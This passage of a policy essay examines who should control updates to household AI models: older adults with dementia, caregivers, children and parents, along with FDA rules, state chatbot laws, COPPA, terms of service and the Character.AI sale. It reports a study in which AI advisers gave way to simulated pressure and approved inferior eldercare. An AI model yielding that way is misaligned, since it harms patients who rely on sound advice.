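Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025), in *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, showed storyboards of imaginary home agents to 16 healthy older adults and to nine people with memory problems, each accompanied by a family caregiver. The healthy participants wanted to control the agent themselves, while the caregivers wanted control because they felt ultimately responsible.

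The people with memory problems mostly wanted the agent to speak up for them as they became less able to do so. One woman wanted the agent written into her legal papers, along with her wishes for her last days, before she lost the ability to decide. A man pictured two family meetings about changes to the agent's support, the first without the agent and the second with it. Another woman feared that her children would ask the agent about her driving and that it would "rat you out". The group was small and mostly low-income, and its members were reacting to drawings. A practical problem also remains, because a developer that can replace the model can also replace the agent these people wanted to speak for them.

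Current models are also unreliable advocates for people receiving care. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) used 450 cases written from clinical guidance on older people, children and animals. A simulated user pressed an AI adviser for up to five turns to approve inferior care. In 112 of the eldercare cases, the same request came from the patient in one version and from the patient's adult child in another. Good advice turned bad more often than in neutral conversations, by 35.4 percentage points when the patient asked and 33.4 when the child did. The difference between those two figures could easily be chance.

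When a caregiver pressed for inferior care, the advisers rarely asked what the patient wanted or suggested checking. They did so in 12.6 per cent of the replies where the advice first went wrong and 17.5 per cent of the final replies where it stayed sound. Another AI model graded the replies. Two medical trainees who reviewed a sample also saw more bad advice under pressure, but the increase they saw was less than half as large as the one the AI grader found. The simulated users were more persistent than many real relatives would be. Still, a daughter who asks such an assistant whether to turn on the reports shouldn't expect it to ask what her father wants.

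Research on robots for people with dementia supports sharing control. *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026) concludes that users and caregivers should both control what a robot senses and its privacy settings. It also reports that people in the early stages do well with simple, familiar devices but become less able to learn new ones. The father could get used to an update this year that he might be unable to learn in three years.

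People with dementia can often choose settings for themselves. In *In-Home Social Robots Design for Cognitive Stimulation Therapy in Dementia Care* (2025), participants who tried a robot that leads mental exercises said how long, how often and at what time of day they wanted sessions. *Co-STAR* (2026), a one-week home trial of such a robot, gives a small example of how someone responded to having it taken away. One participant had assumed she could keep the robot for a month, and asked to have it back when her grandchildren returned to school. Such research has covered settings much more than updates, so there is little direct evidence of how people with dementia cope when a developer changes the model.

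### How the FDA handles changes to medical software

Makers of medical devices have to plan for updates in a way that makers of household assistants don't. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many devices before sale, and in the past a significant change usually required another application. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get future changes approved along with the device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely effects on safety and performance.

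A company whose software detects irregular heartbeats could, for example, plan to retrain it on data from a new sensor and state how accurate the new version must be. If the new version falls short, the company shouldn't release it. Otherwise, the company can release it without applying again, which McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* presents as the main attraction for manufacturers. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some modifications still need a new submission, including significant changes outside the plan, such as a new medical purpose, and most changes to the plan itself.

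The FDA also recommends that the labelling tell users that the device has such a plan and that updates may change how it performs. After each change, however subtle, the maker should revise the labelling and explain what is different. Patients don't get a vote on the changes, but a regulator has examined the tests on their behalf.

Most home assistants fall outside this system. American law defines a medical device largely by its intended use, so an assistant sold for calendars, shopping and conversation isn't one, even if its owner asks it about pills every day. Congress has excluded software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle from the definition, and the FDA has said it doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that only prompts people to follow a set medication schedule. The guidance on change plans applies only to devices that go through one of the FDA's three main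 review routes, so low-risk devices exempt from review don't need a plan.

A company that sold its assistant to advise patients on doses would probably be selling a medical device, because the exemption for software that supports clinical decisions covers only tools for health professionals. In change B, the developer stops the assistant from discussing medicines, which makes it less likely to count as a device. The developer therefore has less reason to fear that the FDA will want to examine its next update.

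## The case for children

English law presumes that the father can decide for himself unless someone shows otherwise, and that his ten-year-old grandson cannot. The boy's mother decides for him, and he could rarely make a binding contract with the developer. But he uses the assistant for homework and company, and he may have views about changing it that neither adult has considered.

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) supports both mother and son. Article 5 requires governments to respect parents' responsibility to guide a child in a way that fits the child's "evolving capacities". Article 12 gives a child who can form views the right to express them in all matters affecting him, and adults must give those views due weight according to his age and maturity. This doesn't give the child a veto, but a parent who never asks for his views gives them no weight. The convention binds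 governments, not mothers or companies, and the United States is the only UN member that hasn't ratified it.

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 25* (2021) applies the convention to digital products. 5Rights Foundation's *Explanatory Notes* (2024) record that the committee consulted more than 1,000 children while drafting it. The committee wants governments to make sure that companies also listen to children when designing products. So the boy has a claim on the developer as well as on his mother. The developer can't ask him personally about change B, but it can test the new model with children before releasing it.

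Parenting for a Digital Future (2021), a blog on family life and technology, observes that children generally want freedom earlier than their parents want to give it. The committee answers with the principle of evolving capacities, under which control should pass gradually to the child, but it sets no ages.

### Assent from five to sixteen

When a child can't give binding consent, doctors and researchers ask for the child's assent alongside the parent's permission. American federal rules on research define assent as affirmative agreement, so a child who merely fails to object hasn't given it. A review board can waive assent if the children are too young, or if the study offers an important benefit they couldn't get elsewhere. The American Academy of Pediatrics adds that doctors shouldn't ask for a child's view unless they mean to weigh it, and that they should tell the child if treatment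 will go ahead regardless.

By that standard, nobody should ask the boy to agree to the security patch in change A or the new model in change B, because both will happen whatever he says. His mother could still ask what he'll miss about the old model and help him find it elsewhere. In change C, she can choose whether to receive reports of his conversations, so his agreement matters most there.

Children's ability to make decisions depends on their age. In 1982 Weithorn and Campbell asked 96 people aged 9, 14, 18 and 21 to make hypothetical medical decisions. The 14-year-olds did about as well as the adults. The nine-year-olds understood and reasoned less well, but mostly chose the same sensible options. Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019) tested more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries, and found that reasoning in calm conditions reached adult levels at around 16, while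 self-restraint kept developing into adulthood. A 16-year-old may therefore judge a privacy setting as well as a parent does, but still find it hard to stop talking to a flattering AI companion late at night.

A five-year-old can't foresee what would happen if the assistant reported to his mother, and may think the assistant is alive. His parent should decide on a change, explain it to him in a sentence and watch how he reacts, since he can show that a new voice frightens him. A ten-year-old understands that his mother would read what he says, and can suggest which subjects should stay private. If he objects, she should look for a narrower change, though she may overrule him to address a particular danger. By 16, the parent should have to justify overriding him with evidence of a serious risk.

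### What parents can change in ChatGPT and Family Link

A teenager has to accept an invitation to link accounts before a parent can use ChatGPT's parental controls. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that the parent can then manage some settings, set quiet hours and receive safety notifications in limited situations, but can't read the teenager's conversations. Either of them can end the link at any time. If the teenager ends it, OpenAI tells the parent, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting parental controls starting today*.

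OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists settings that a parent can change, including an extra filter for sensitive content and permission to use the teenager's conversations to improve OpenAI's models. Both are on by default. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* reports that in July 2026 the company began alerting parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity. It also began letting parents make Study Mode, which coaches pupils towards an answer, the default for every new chat. For a teenager who mainly wants quick answers, that default changes the assistant more than many model updates do.

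According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, OpenAI itself automatically moves people into a more protective version of ChatGPT if they give an age of 13 to 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. This can protect a teenager whose parents have never opened the settings, but an adult whom the software mistakes for a minor also gets the teenage version.

Google's Family Link lets parents supervise a child's whole Google account, but they can only allow or block the Gemini assistant, according to Oberoi (2026) in *Google could soon let parents set daily Gemini time limits*. Google appears to be working on daily limits, with a lockout screen that shows when the child can use Gemini again.

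On 1 December 2026 Google added Ask Family Link, a Gemini-powered assistant that helps parents manage controls and understand their children's screen time by asking (Brooks, 2026, *Ask Family Link makes managing parental controls easier*). It is launching only in the United States and in English (KBY Technologies, *Ask Family Link*). Parents who gave up on the old menus will probably use the controls more. But a parent can also now change a child's settings with one typed sentence in the middle of an argument, when the child is least likely to be heard. Google could have the assistant suggest that the parent tell the child first.

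Google and OpenAI differ most over who can end parental supervision. American children could once leave Family Link supervision at 13 without a parent's agreement. Google began requiring a parent's approval in January 2026, after a campaigner publicised the company's emails telling children about this option. A 15-year-old now needs permission to leave Family Link supervision but can unlink from a parent in ChatGPT at any time. OpenAI's rule allows for teenagers' growing independence, and also helps the company keep customers who might otherwise leave. Under Google's rule, teenagers cannot end the supervision themselves even if the parent is using it harmfully.

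### What state laws let parents, companies and children decide

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the American state laws on companion chatbots as of 1 September 2026. The states are California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. All twelve laws require a company to disclose that its chatbot is an AI and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm. All except the New York and Rhode Island laws also impose duties towards minors, which generally include giving parents some controls. Since that date, California has rewritten its rules for children, and New York has passed a second law that is among the strictest anywhere.

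The New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026), which the governor signed on 28 October, bars twelve features for users under 18 from 1 January 2027, even if their parents consent. An assistant may not suggest to children that it has human emotions or a personal relationship with them, flatter them, give personal opinions or encourage them to keep their conversations secret. It also may not use what they said about their health or personal matters more than 12 hours earlier or in any previous session. A Florida bill that failed this year would have let parents override its protections, according to Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*.

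The memory rule shows what can go wrong when nobody in the family can make an exception. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) repeats an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and the next day asks about a chocolate bar with peanuts in it. The law may bar the assistant from using the earlier remark to warn the child, even though most parents would want it to remember the allergy.

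California leaves more to parents. Its new law, Adam's Law, is reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). From July 2027, it requires companies to turn off long-term conversational memory and push notifications for children by default, and to limit children's use to an hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these defaults, and if no parent's account is linked, nobody can. The law requires companies to let parents block access for children under 16, but not for older teenagers. It also relaxes the memory rule slightly at 16.

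Nebraska comes closest to treating a teenager as the person in charge. Its act, in force from July 2027, requires companies to offer privacy and account tools to minors themselves. Companies must also offer them to parents of children under 13, but to parents of older children only "as appropriate based on relevant risks". The state is stricter about social media, where a parent must authorise any minor's account and can later revoke that consent, according to CSG Midwest's *Nebraska among states with new laws in 2025* (2025).

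Adam's Law also requires a company to assess the risks to children, and take reasonable steps to reduce them, before releasing a "substantial modification", meaning an update that materially changes what the chatbot does or how well it does it. If the assessment finds increased risk, an independent auditor must examine the chatbot before release, although the audit rules exempt companies with revenue under $500 million until 2032. Change B would probably need an assessment, at least if the assistant counts as a companion chatbot. But the assessment concerns harm, so it wouldn't cover the loss of some old jokes.

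Children get little say under any of these laws. In California a company must test its safety controls with samples of children and parents every two years, and a child who suffers actual harm can sue. Under the New York act only the attorney general can sue, though anyone can send a complaint. Neither act requires a company to warn a child before it changes his assistant's manner. When New York's bans take effect in January, no one will have to explain to children why some of their assistants have become colder overnight, much as assistants in China did in July.

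### Whose age counts on a shared device

Nebraska's act protects a "minor account holder", and Georgia General Assembly's *SB 540* (2026) defines a minor account by the age of the person who holds it. The boy in the invented household talks to an assistant registered to his mother, so both laws could fail to cover him. Nebraska also excludes voice assistants on consumer devices. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), California's definition of a companion chatbot excludes them too, though the underlying statute limits that exclusion to devices that don't sustain a relationship with the user.

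California's law depends on the user's age, but companies will usually learn it from a signal sent by the device or app store. A tablet set up for the mother will signal an adult user even when her son is using it. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) points out that a company can instead apply the children's protections to everyone.

The New York act's requirements also depend on who the user is, and its definition is broad enough to cover a general household assistant. A company may provide the barred features only after it has used an approved method to determine that the user isn't a minor. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reports that companies must offer several ways to check. But if the daughter proves her age when she opens the account, that doesn't establish the age of the next person who talks to the kitchen speaker. A cautious company might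 therefore give everyone who uses the speaker the child's version. A rule meant to protect the boy would then deprive his grandfather of help he relies on, because the assistant could no longer use what the grandfather told it yesterday about his tablets.

The assistant could learn to tell the voices apart, but it would then have to collect a ten-year-old's voiceprint. A reasonable compromise would be for the assistant to speak aloud as if the youngest regular user were listening, and to apply the stricter memory rules only to the child's own conversations. It would still need a way to separate those conversations. Each person could select a profile, for example, but the father may forget to select his.

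### COPPA and asking parents again

American law already has a model for asking a parent again when a product changes. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which Congress passed in 1998, covers children under 13. If a company's service is aimed at children, or the company actually knows that a user is under 13, it must get a parent's verifiable consent before it collects personal information from the child. Under the Federal Trade Commission's rule, it must ask again before it materially changes the collection, use or disclosure that the parent agreed to.

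A parent's general agreement at the start doesn't cover everything that follows. According to an early FTC guide, a company with consent to take a child's details for contests must ask again before offering the child chat rooms, and one with consent to pass details to sellers of stuffed animals must ask again before passing them to sellers of diet pills. The rule also forbids a company from requiring more information than an activity reasonably needs, and lets a parent see what it has collected, stop further use and have the data deleted. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million after the government accused it of keeping children's Alexa recordings and failing to honour parents' deletion requests.

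But COPPA concerns data, so the developer in change B would need new consent from the boy's mother if it started passing his conversations to another company to train its models, but not if it only made the assistant brisker. The rule also covers only information that a company collects from children, so it doesn't cover the school emails that a parent forwards to Google's CC.

COPPA requires the parent's consent but not the child's. It even helps with change C, because it gives a mother the legal right to review what her son has told the assistant. A better rule for assistants would keep the second request for consent, extend it to changes in how the assistant treats a child, and add a notice the child can understand. Companies would have to limit these requests to significant changes, or parents would soon approve them without reading them.

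### The end of Moxie

In December 2024 Embodied, a small American company, told families it was closing. It made Moxie, a robot costing about $800 that talked with children aged roughly five to ten and helped them practise social skills. Embodied said an expected round of funding had fallen through. Moxie depended on the company's servers for conversation, so it would soon stop talking. Embodied offered no general refund.

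When the developer Embodied went bankrupt, parents had to explain this to children who thought of its robot, Moxie, as a friend. The company gave parents a letter to read aloud, written as if it came from the fictional laboratory that had sent Moxie into the world. Some parents posted videos of children crying at the news. The videos are weak evidence of how most children coped, but many of these families had bought the robot because their child found friendships difficult.

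The letter was kind and gave the children the explanation they deserved, but it came after the decision. A child told a month ahead could have said goodbye in his own time or chosen what to do with the robot, and assent can mean little more than that when a company has run out of money.

Later that month Embodied announced a way to keep some robots working. Its engineers released OpenMoxie, free software that lets owners run the robot from a home computer if they installed a final update before the company's servers shut down. Owners have to connect it to an outside language model and follow technical instructions, so whether a child could keep Moxie depended partly on the parents' skills. Parents who set it up also took over much of the developer's power and could change how Moxie talked to their child without any company being able to stop them.

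### When protection becomes surveillance

In change C, the mother sets the assistant to report her son's conversations to her. She has good reasons, and General comment No. 25 accepts that parents monitor children, but it says the monitoring should be proportionate and fit the child's evolving capacities. A report of everything he says is hard to defend on that basis when an alert about a stranger's message would be enough.

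Full reports on her child may not tell a mother much. Stattin and Kerr (2000) studied 703 Swedish 14-year-olds and their parents, and found that parents knew about their children's lives mainly because the children chose to tell them, and much less because the parents set rules or asked questions. Hawk and colleagues (2013) followed 497 Dutch adolescents and their parents for three years. When adolescents felt that their parents invaded their privacy, the parents knew less about them a year later, partly because the adolescents had become more secretive. Neither study involved AI or ten-year-olds, and parents may monitor children more when the children are already in trouble. Still, a mother who turns on full reports probably risks her child choosing to tell her less.

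Ghosh and colleagues (2018) read 736 reviews of parental-control apps that children and teenagers had posted on Google's app store, and 76 per cent gave one star. That figure probably overstates how much children dislike these apps, because angry users write more reviews than contented ones. Some young reviewers liked apps that helped them limit their own use, so they weren't objecting to every restriction.

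For a ten-year-old, limited alerts like those suggested for his grandfather seem right. He and his mother could list a few dangers, such as threats or an adult asking to meet him, and review the list every year. She shouldn't rely on alerts alone, though. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new teen safety features have been branded an 'unacceptable risk'* covers a critical report on OpenAI's controls and says parents aren't getting the warnings they expect.

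Suppose that the boy is 15 and asks the assistant what to do because an adult at home hits him. If that adult is the account holder, the reports in change C would send his request for help to the person he fears. Telling him that the reports exist would only discourage him from asking. The product must therefore keep some conversations private from the household, whatever the settings, and put him in touch with someone outside the household.

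Adam's Law partly recognises this. When a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent, connect the child with a crisis line, or do both. It must not notify the parent if that would risk serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child when it notifies a parent. The law also expressly allows a chatbot to give children information about abuse and neglect. An earlier draft, which the Assembly committee analysed in July, would have required companies to alert parents within 12 hours of a substantial risk of any of several harms. The final version gives teenagers more privacy from their parents. But if a company knows that a child has seriously harmed himself because of his conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable, and that clause doesn't repeat the exception for cases where notifying the parent would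 put the child at risk.

New York's act has no such provision for abuse. Under the act, the assistant may not discourage a child from seeking help from professionals or "appropriate adults", who needn't be his parents. But it also may not encourage him to keep their conversations secret, so it might break the law if it advised him not to show a conversation about abuse to the adult who hits him. If he came back the next day, the assistant couldn't use what he had told it.

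Human counsellors in California follow a better procedure than the one in Adam's Law. Young people aged 12 and over can consent to outpatient counselling themselves if the professional judges them mature enough. The professional involves a parent unless, after talking to the young person, they decide this would be inappropriate. Adam's Law only requires the company to tell the child that it is notifying their parent, though asking the child first might reveal that the parent is the danger.

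### The parents' reply

Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. His parents have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him. In the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, they say that companies released powerful chatbots to children with vastly inadequate protections. Many parents would add that they can hardly be blamed for missing a danger if the product hides it from them. Courts have not yet decided how responsible the companies are. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October over harm to children and deception of adults.

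Parents can also point out that a child's conversations aren't private even when his mother can't read them, because the company stores them, scans them with software, and may have staff review some. It seems strange to let a company's staff read a ten-year-old's worries but keep them from his mother. As with adults, the child most attached to a harmful companion may object most strongly to losing it. Research on ordinary families that communicate well is also no help to a mother whose son has stopped talking to her.

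This is a strong case for time limits, for alerts and for letting a parent switch the assistant off for a young child. It also justifies a parent reading her child's conversations when she has a specific reason to fear for him. It is a weaker case for reading everything indefinitely, because the company's access to the child's conversations is a reason to restrict the company too. It hardly justifies reading them secretly, except perhaps for a short time when telling the child would put him in danger.

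Parents have their own complaint against developers, which children share, when notice of a change comes too late or is hard to understand. Under care ethics, someone should follow up with the people affected by a change, and for a child that person is the parent. The mother can't prepare her son for change B if she learns of it when he does. She needs notice early enough to try the new model herself, in language plain enough to read to him.

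## Whether accepting the terms of service settles the question

Developers can answer the mother who wants earlier notice, and most other complaints about change B, by pointing out that before using the assistant, the account holder accepted terms that let the company change it. This answer has some force, because nobody who subscribes to an AI service in 2026 can reasonably expect it to stay the same, the company told her it would make changes, and she can cancel. But how much she agreed to depends on the wording of the terms, which varies from company to company.

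### What the terms allow

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover ChatGPT users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The table compares them with the American versions of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), Google's general terms and Amazon's *Alexa Terms of Use* (2026). Two of the entries for Amazon come from clauses it has used for years.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Amazon (Alexa) |
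|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 1 January 2026 | 8 October 2025 | 22 May 2024 | 14 May 2026 |
| Right to change the service | Yes | Yes, at any time | Yes | Yes (long-standing clause) |
| Right to change the terms | Yes | Yes, at its discretion | Yes, for listed reasons | Yes, by posting new ones (long-standing clause) |
| Notice of a changed service | Only before ending a service | None required | Reasonable notice if a material change harms people's use | None required |
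| Notice of changed terms | At least 30 days if the change is materially harmful | Posting is enough | Reasonable notice if the change is material | Posting is enough |
| Exceptions | Other new terms apply once posted | Tries to warn before ending a service, except in urgent cases | Urgent cases; terms for new features | Not needed |
| Remedy | Stop using it | Stop using it | Export data and leave | Stop using it |
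| Sharing an account | Banned | Banned | No general ban | Expected |
| Other people's use | Holder responsible for all activity | Holder responsible for all activity | Holder must keep the account secure | Holder accepts the terms for everyone |

OpenAI promises notice mainly of changes to its terms, not to the assistant itself. It must give the daughter at least 30 days' warning of a change to the terms that materially harms her, but it can replace the model without notice. Anthropic and OpenAI both promise 30 days' notice of a higher subscription price, but neither would have to warn her before its assistant stopped discussing her father's medicines. Google's written terms are better, although Google would be the first to judge whether a change such as a brisker manner harms anyone's use.

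Under a services agreement OpenAI was using in 2025, the company emails business customers when an update materially reduces what the service can do, and they then have five business days to terminate. OpenAI can evidently recognise such updates and notify the people they affect. Individual ChatGPT subscribers have no equivalent right under the American terms.

If a change causes a loss, the user has little recourse under the contract beyond leaving the service. Anthropic disclaims liability for any change to its services. OpenAI limits its total liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the last 12 months, and it sends most disputes to individual arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening the account. Local law can override both limits.

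Companion apps, whose users may have the most to lose, have used similar wording. Character.AI's 2023 terms let the company modify or discontinue its service with or without notice.

The contracts also differ by region. Europeans who use ChatGPT accept OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, either by confirming that they agree or by using the service. Anthropic has a separate contract for Europeans through an Irish company, and under the British *Alexa Terms of Use* (2025), users contract with a Luxembourg company. In the EU, Article 19 of the Digital Content Directive applies regardless of the terms of these contracts.

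### How American courts treat changed terms

American courts have been less willing to treat silence as agreement to these contracts than the companies that write them. The leading case is *Douglas v. Talk America*, decided in 2007 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Joe Douglas had signed up for long-distance calls with AOL. Talk America bought that business, added new charges and an arbitration clause, and posted the revised contract on its website without telling him. Douglas paid automatically by credit card, so he had little reason to visit the site, and he kept using the service for four years. When he sued over the charges, the company argued that his continued use bound him to arbitrate. The court disagreed, because a customer can't accept an offer he doesn't know about and has no duty to keep checking a website for one.

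Customers can't easily give up that protection in advance. Safeway's online grocery customers had accepted terms that made them responsible for checking for changes. Safeway charged more online than in its shops, despite promising not to, and later amended the terms to allow this. In 2014 a federal court in California held that the amendment didn't bind customers who had registered before it, and Safeway ended up owing them more than $30 million. A federal court in Texas had gone further in 2009, refusing to enforce Blockbuster's arbitration clause because Blockbuster could change it at any time, even for disputes that had already begun.

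Notifying users of a change doesn't always make it binding either. In *Badie v. Bank of America* (1998), the bank had sent credit-card customers leaflets with their bills announcing a new arbitration clause. A California appeals court held that the bank's right to change its terms covered only matters the original agreement had dealt with, so the bank couldn't use it to add an entirely new kind of term.

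Companies usually have a stronger case when they send a clear email about new terms or require a click, and keep proof. In *Jackson v. Amazon* (2023), Amazon couldn't show that it had told its delivery drivers about new terms, so the Ninth Circuit applied the old ones. Anthropic treats continued use after it posts new terms as agreement, but under this case law that rule may not bind an American customer who never saw the post.

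These rulings don't help the daughter much with change B, however. The developer is using a power it reserved in the original contract, which she accepted, rather than proposing a new term for her to accept or reject. A court could still ask whether the developer used that power in good faith or broke a specific promise, but no court in these cases forced a company to keep a product as it was.

The FTC makes a similar distinction. In 2004 it took action against Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading products. The company had promised not to share customers' information, then rewrote its privacy policy to allow it. The FTC alleged that applying the new policy to information the company already held was unfair. It brought a similar complaint in 2023 against a genetic-testing company, 1Health.io. In February 2024 FTC staff warned AI companies that they could break the law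 by loosening their data practices, for instance to train models on customers' data, and disclosing the change only through a quiet, retroactive amendment.

That staff guidance is not binding, and it concerns promises about data. If the developer had promised not to train on the father's conversations, it would be risky to drop the promise quietly and train on the conversations it already had. But the guidance wouldn't stop the developer from making his assistant colder.

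### People who agreed to nothing

All of this concerns the person who accepted the terms. The father, the boy and the carer never did.

In 2021 the Ninth Circuit considered whether Alexa's terms bind people who never accepted them. A group of children had sued Amazon for recording them without consent, and Amazon sought arbitration because their parents had accepted the terms. The court refused because the children had signed nothing and their claims rested on state recording laws, not on their parents' contracts. The ruling was unpublished, so it has limited weight as precedent, and it decided only whether the case belonged in court or in arbitration.

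Giving the boy his own account wouldn't help the developer much. In most American states a minor can cancel a contract until he comes of age and for a reasonable time afterwards, but he has to cancel all of it. In 2012 a federal court in Illinois held that minors who were still using Facebook couldn't escape a clause in its terms, because they were keeping the contract's benefits while rejecting its burdens. Likewise, if the boy objects to change B, he can give up the assistant but can't keep it on the old terms. OpenAI requires users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but that permission doesn't show whether the child agrees.

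Accepting the terms also doesn't settle the question for adults who lack mental capacity. American courts can set aside a contract that a person was unable to understand, though they may leave past dealings alone if the terms were fair and the other side had no reason to know of the incapacity. English courts generally ask whether the other side knew or should have known about it, and a company that signs people up through a web form rarely knows.

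Suppose the father opened an account himself while he understood what he was doing. Two years later, when he no longer follows such things, the developer posts new terms. On the developer's theory, he accepts them the next time he asks the assistant what day it is. Continued use is weak evidence of agreement from anyone, since few people study these notices, and it is no evidence that the father agreed.

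OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both forbid a customer to make her account available to anyone else, so if the daughter lets her father talk through her ChatGPT account, she breaks the contract. The ban is a reasonable defence against stolen passwords and people splitting one subscription. But a developer can't easily claim that "users" agreed to its changes when, under its own terms, some of the people talking to the assistant shouldn't be using it. Household products need different terms, and a product that each adult joins separately, like Google's CC, avoids some of this problem.

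### Whether an account holder can accept for everyone

Under a clause in Amazon's Alexa terms, anyone who uses Alexa accepts the terms for themselves and for "all other persons who use Alexa under your account". Amazon's terms for devices include a similar clause covering all members of the household (Amazon, 2024), and the terms for Kids+, its children's service, repeat it (Amazon, 2025).

There is a decent practical case for letting the account holder's acceptance settle the question. One person already signs for the broadband or the lease, and everyone else in the home lives with the result. No company could get a signature from every guest who asks a kitchen speaker about the weather, and the account holder is better placed than a company like Amazon to tell guests what the speaker does.

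But the clause can't itself give the daughter authority to accept for others. Under ordinary agency law, one person can bind another only if the other person authorised her or acted in a way that led outsiders to think he had. The daughter's statement that she speaks for her father isn't enough. He would have to ask her to accept for him, or give her a power of attorney that covers it. She can make many everyday decisions for her son, although the Alexa case suggests that her acceptance doesn't settle his own legal claims. As the carer's employer, she can set reasonable conditions of work, but she can't consent to a recording on the carer's behalf. California, for example, generally prohibits recording a confidential conversation unless everyone in it agrees.

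OpenAI takes more care over this than Amazon, requiring anyone who uses its services on another person's behalf to have the authority to accept the terms for them. That is the right requirement, but the daughter has to judge for herself whether she meets it, and she is unlikely to notice that she doesn't.

An account holder can accept responsibility for how others use the assistant. She can promise to stop her son from using it to harass a classmate, and to answer for it if he does. Anthropic goes furthest in its American terms, holding her responsible for all activity under the account and also asking her to cover its losses from claims arising out of her use of the service. OpenAI asks only businesses for that kind of indemnity. The household clause seems sound as a way to make her responsible for what other people do with the assistant, but close to worthless as a way for her to agree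 on their behalf to what she or the developer does with it.

OpenAI already handles one shared-control problem better than this. When an employer takes over an account opened with a work email address, its administrator can read the account's contents and restrict access, but OpenAI promises to tell the user first unless the employer has already done so. The father in change C is in much the same position as that employee, with his daughter as the administrator. Few people would call notifying the employee an unreasonable burden on OpenAI.

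### The sale of Character.AI

The account holder agreed to let a particular company change the assistant, but contracts usually let that company transfer this power to another. Under OpenAI's terms, for instance, OpenAI may transfer its rights to a successor, while users may not transfer theirs.

Character.AI entered bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Two days later, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice listing nine conditions for any buyer, according to *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026). The conditions included effective age checks, an end to characters posing as therapists, doctors and lawyers, and no training on chats beyond what users had consented to. At that stage, the attorneys general only reserved the right to object.

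Whether users had agreed to a sale was in dispute. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous". The policy allowed the company to transfer personal information if it was sold, but the company had updated the policy on 1 July, when it was already looking for a buyer. The office wanted to know what earlier versions had contained and how the company had told users about the changes. It also quoted the chatbot assuring people that their conversations would not go elsewhere without their explicit permission, a clear promise that the chatbot had no power to keep.

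In November Character.AI chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. The judge let the bid proceed on condition that Character.AI name the firm behind it. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) identifies that firm as Octave Advisors, a New York investment company. According to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026), the signed contract priced the platform at $10 million and depended on a court order moving users' chats without anyone's further consent. Character.AI's promises to the buyer about privacy would lapse when the sale closed. The buyer made no commitments on privacy or safety after that, and the order could not impose duties the buyer hadn't agreed to.

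By then the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general, and it formally objected. At the states' urging, the court had also appointed a monitor to review the sale. In *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), the Oregon Department of Justice objects that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data. It reports more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

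The objections seem to have had some effect. On 2 December the company announced the result of the auction in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won with a bid of more than $32 million but will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. Adults will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. Disney is paying $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The sale still needs the court's approval. A hearing is due on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month.

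For many adult users this is better than the alternative, since without a buyer the characters would probably have ended up like Doubao's. Requiring every user to opt in, as a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology suggested to Smalley, would protect people's chats, but it might leave a buyer with too few users to keep the service running. The exclusion of minors is incomplete because it depends on the ages in the company's records, and the states have warned that the company may have filed some children's data as adult data. If a child talked to a character through a parent's account, those chats would go to the new owner along with the parent's.

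Nearly all of the dispute has been about data and safety. The buyer, Smirks and Pangs, is also acquiring the AI models and the brand, which give it the power to retrain a character, rewrite its instructions or switch it off. It has said it will maintain Character.AI's safety and privacy standards, but that doesn't commit it to keeping anyone's character the same. *Douglas* also involved a customer whose provider had sold its business. Under that ruling, Smirks and Pangs couldn't bind an American user to new terms just by posting them on a website. But if the terms it inherits still let the owner modify the service without notice, it could, on its first day as owner, change how every character talks.

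## Whether an assistant can keep several people's authority apart

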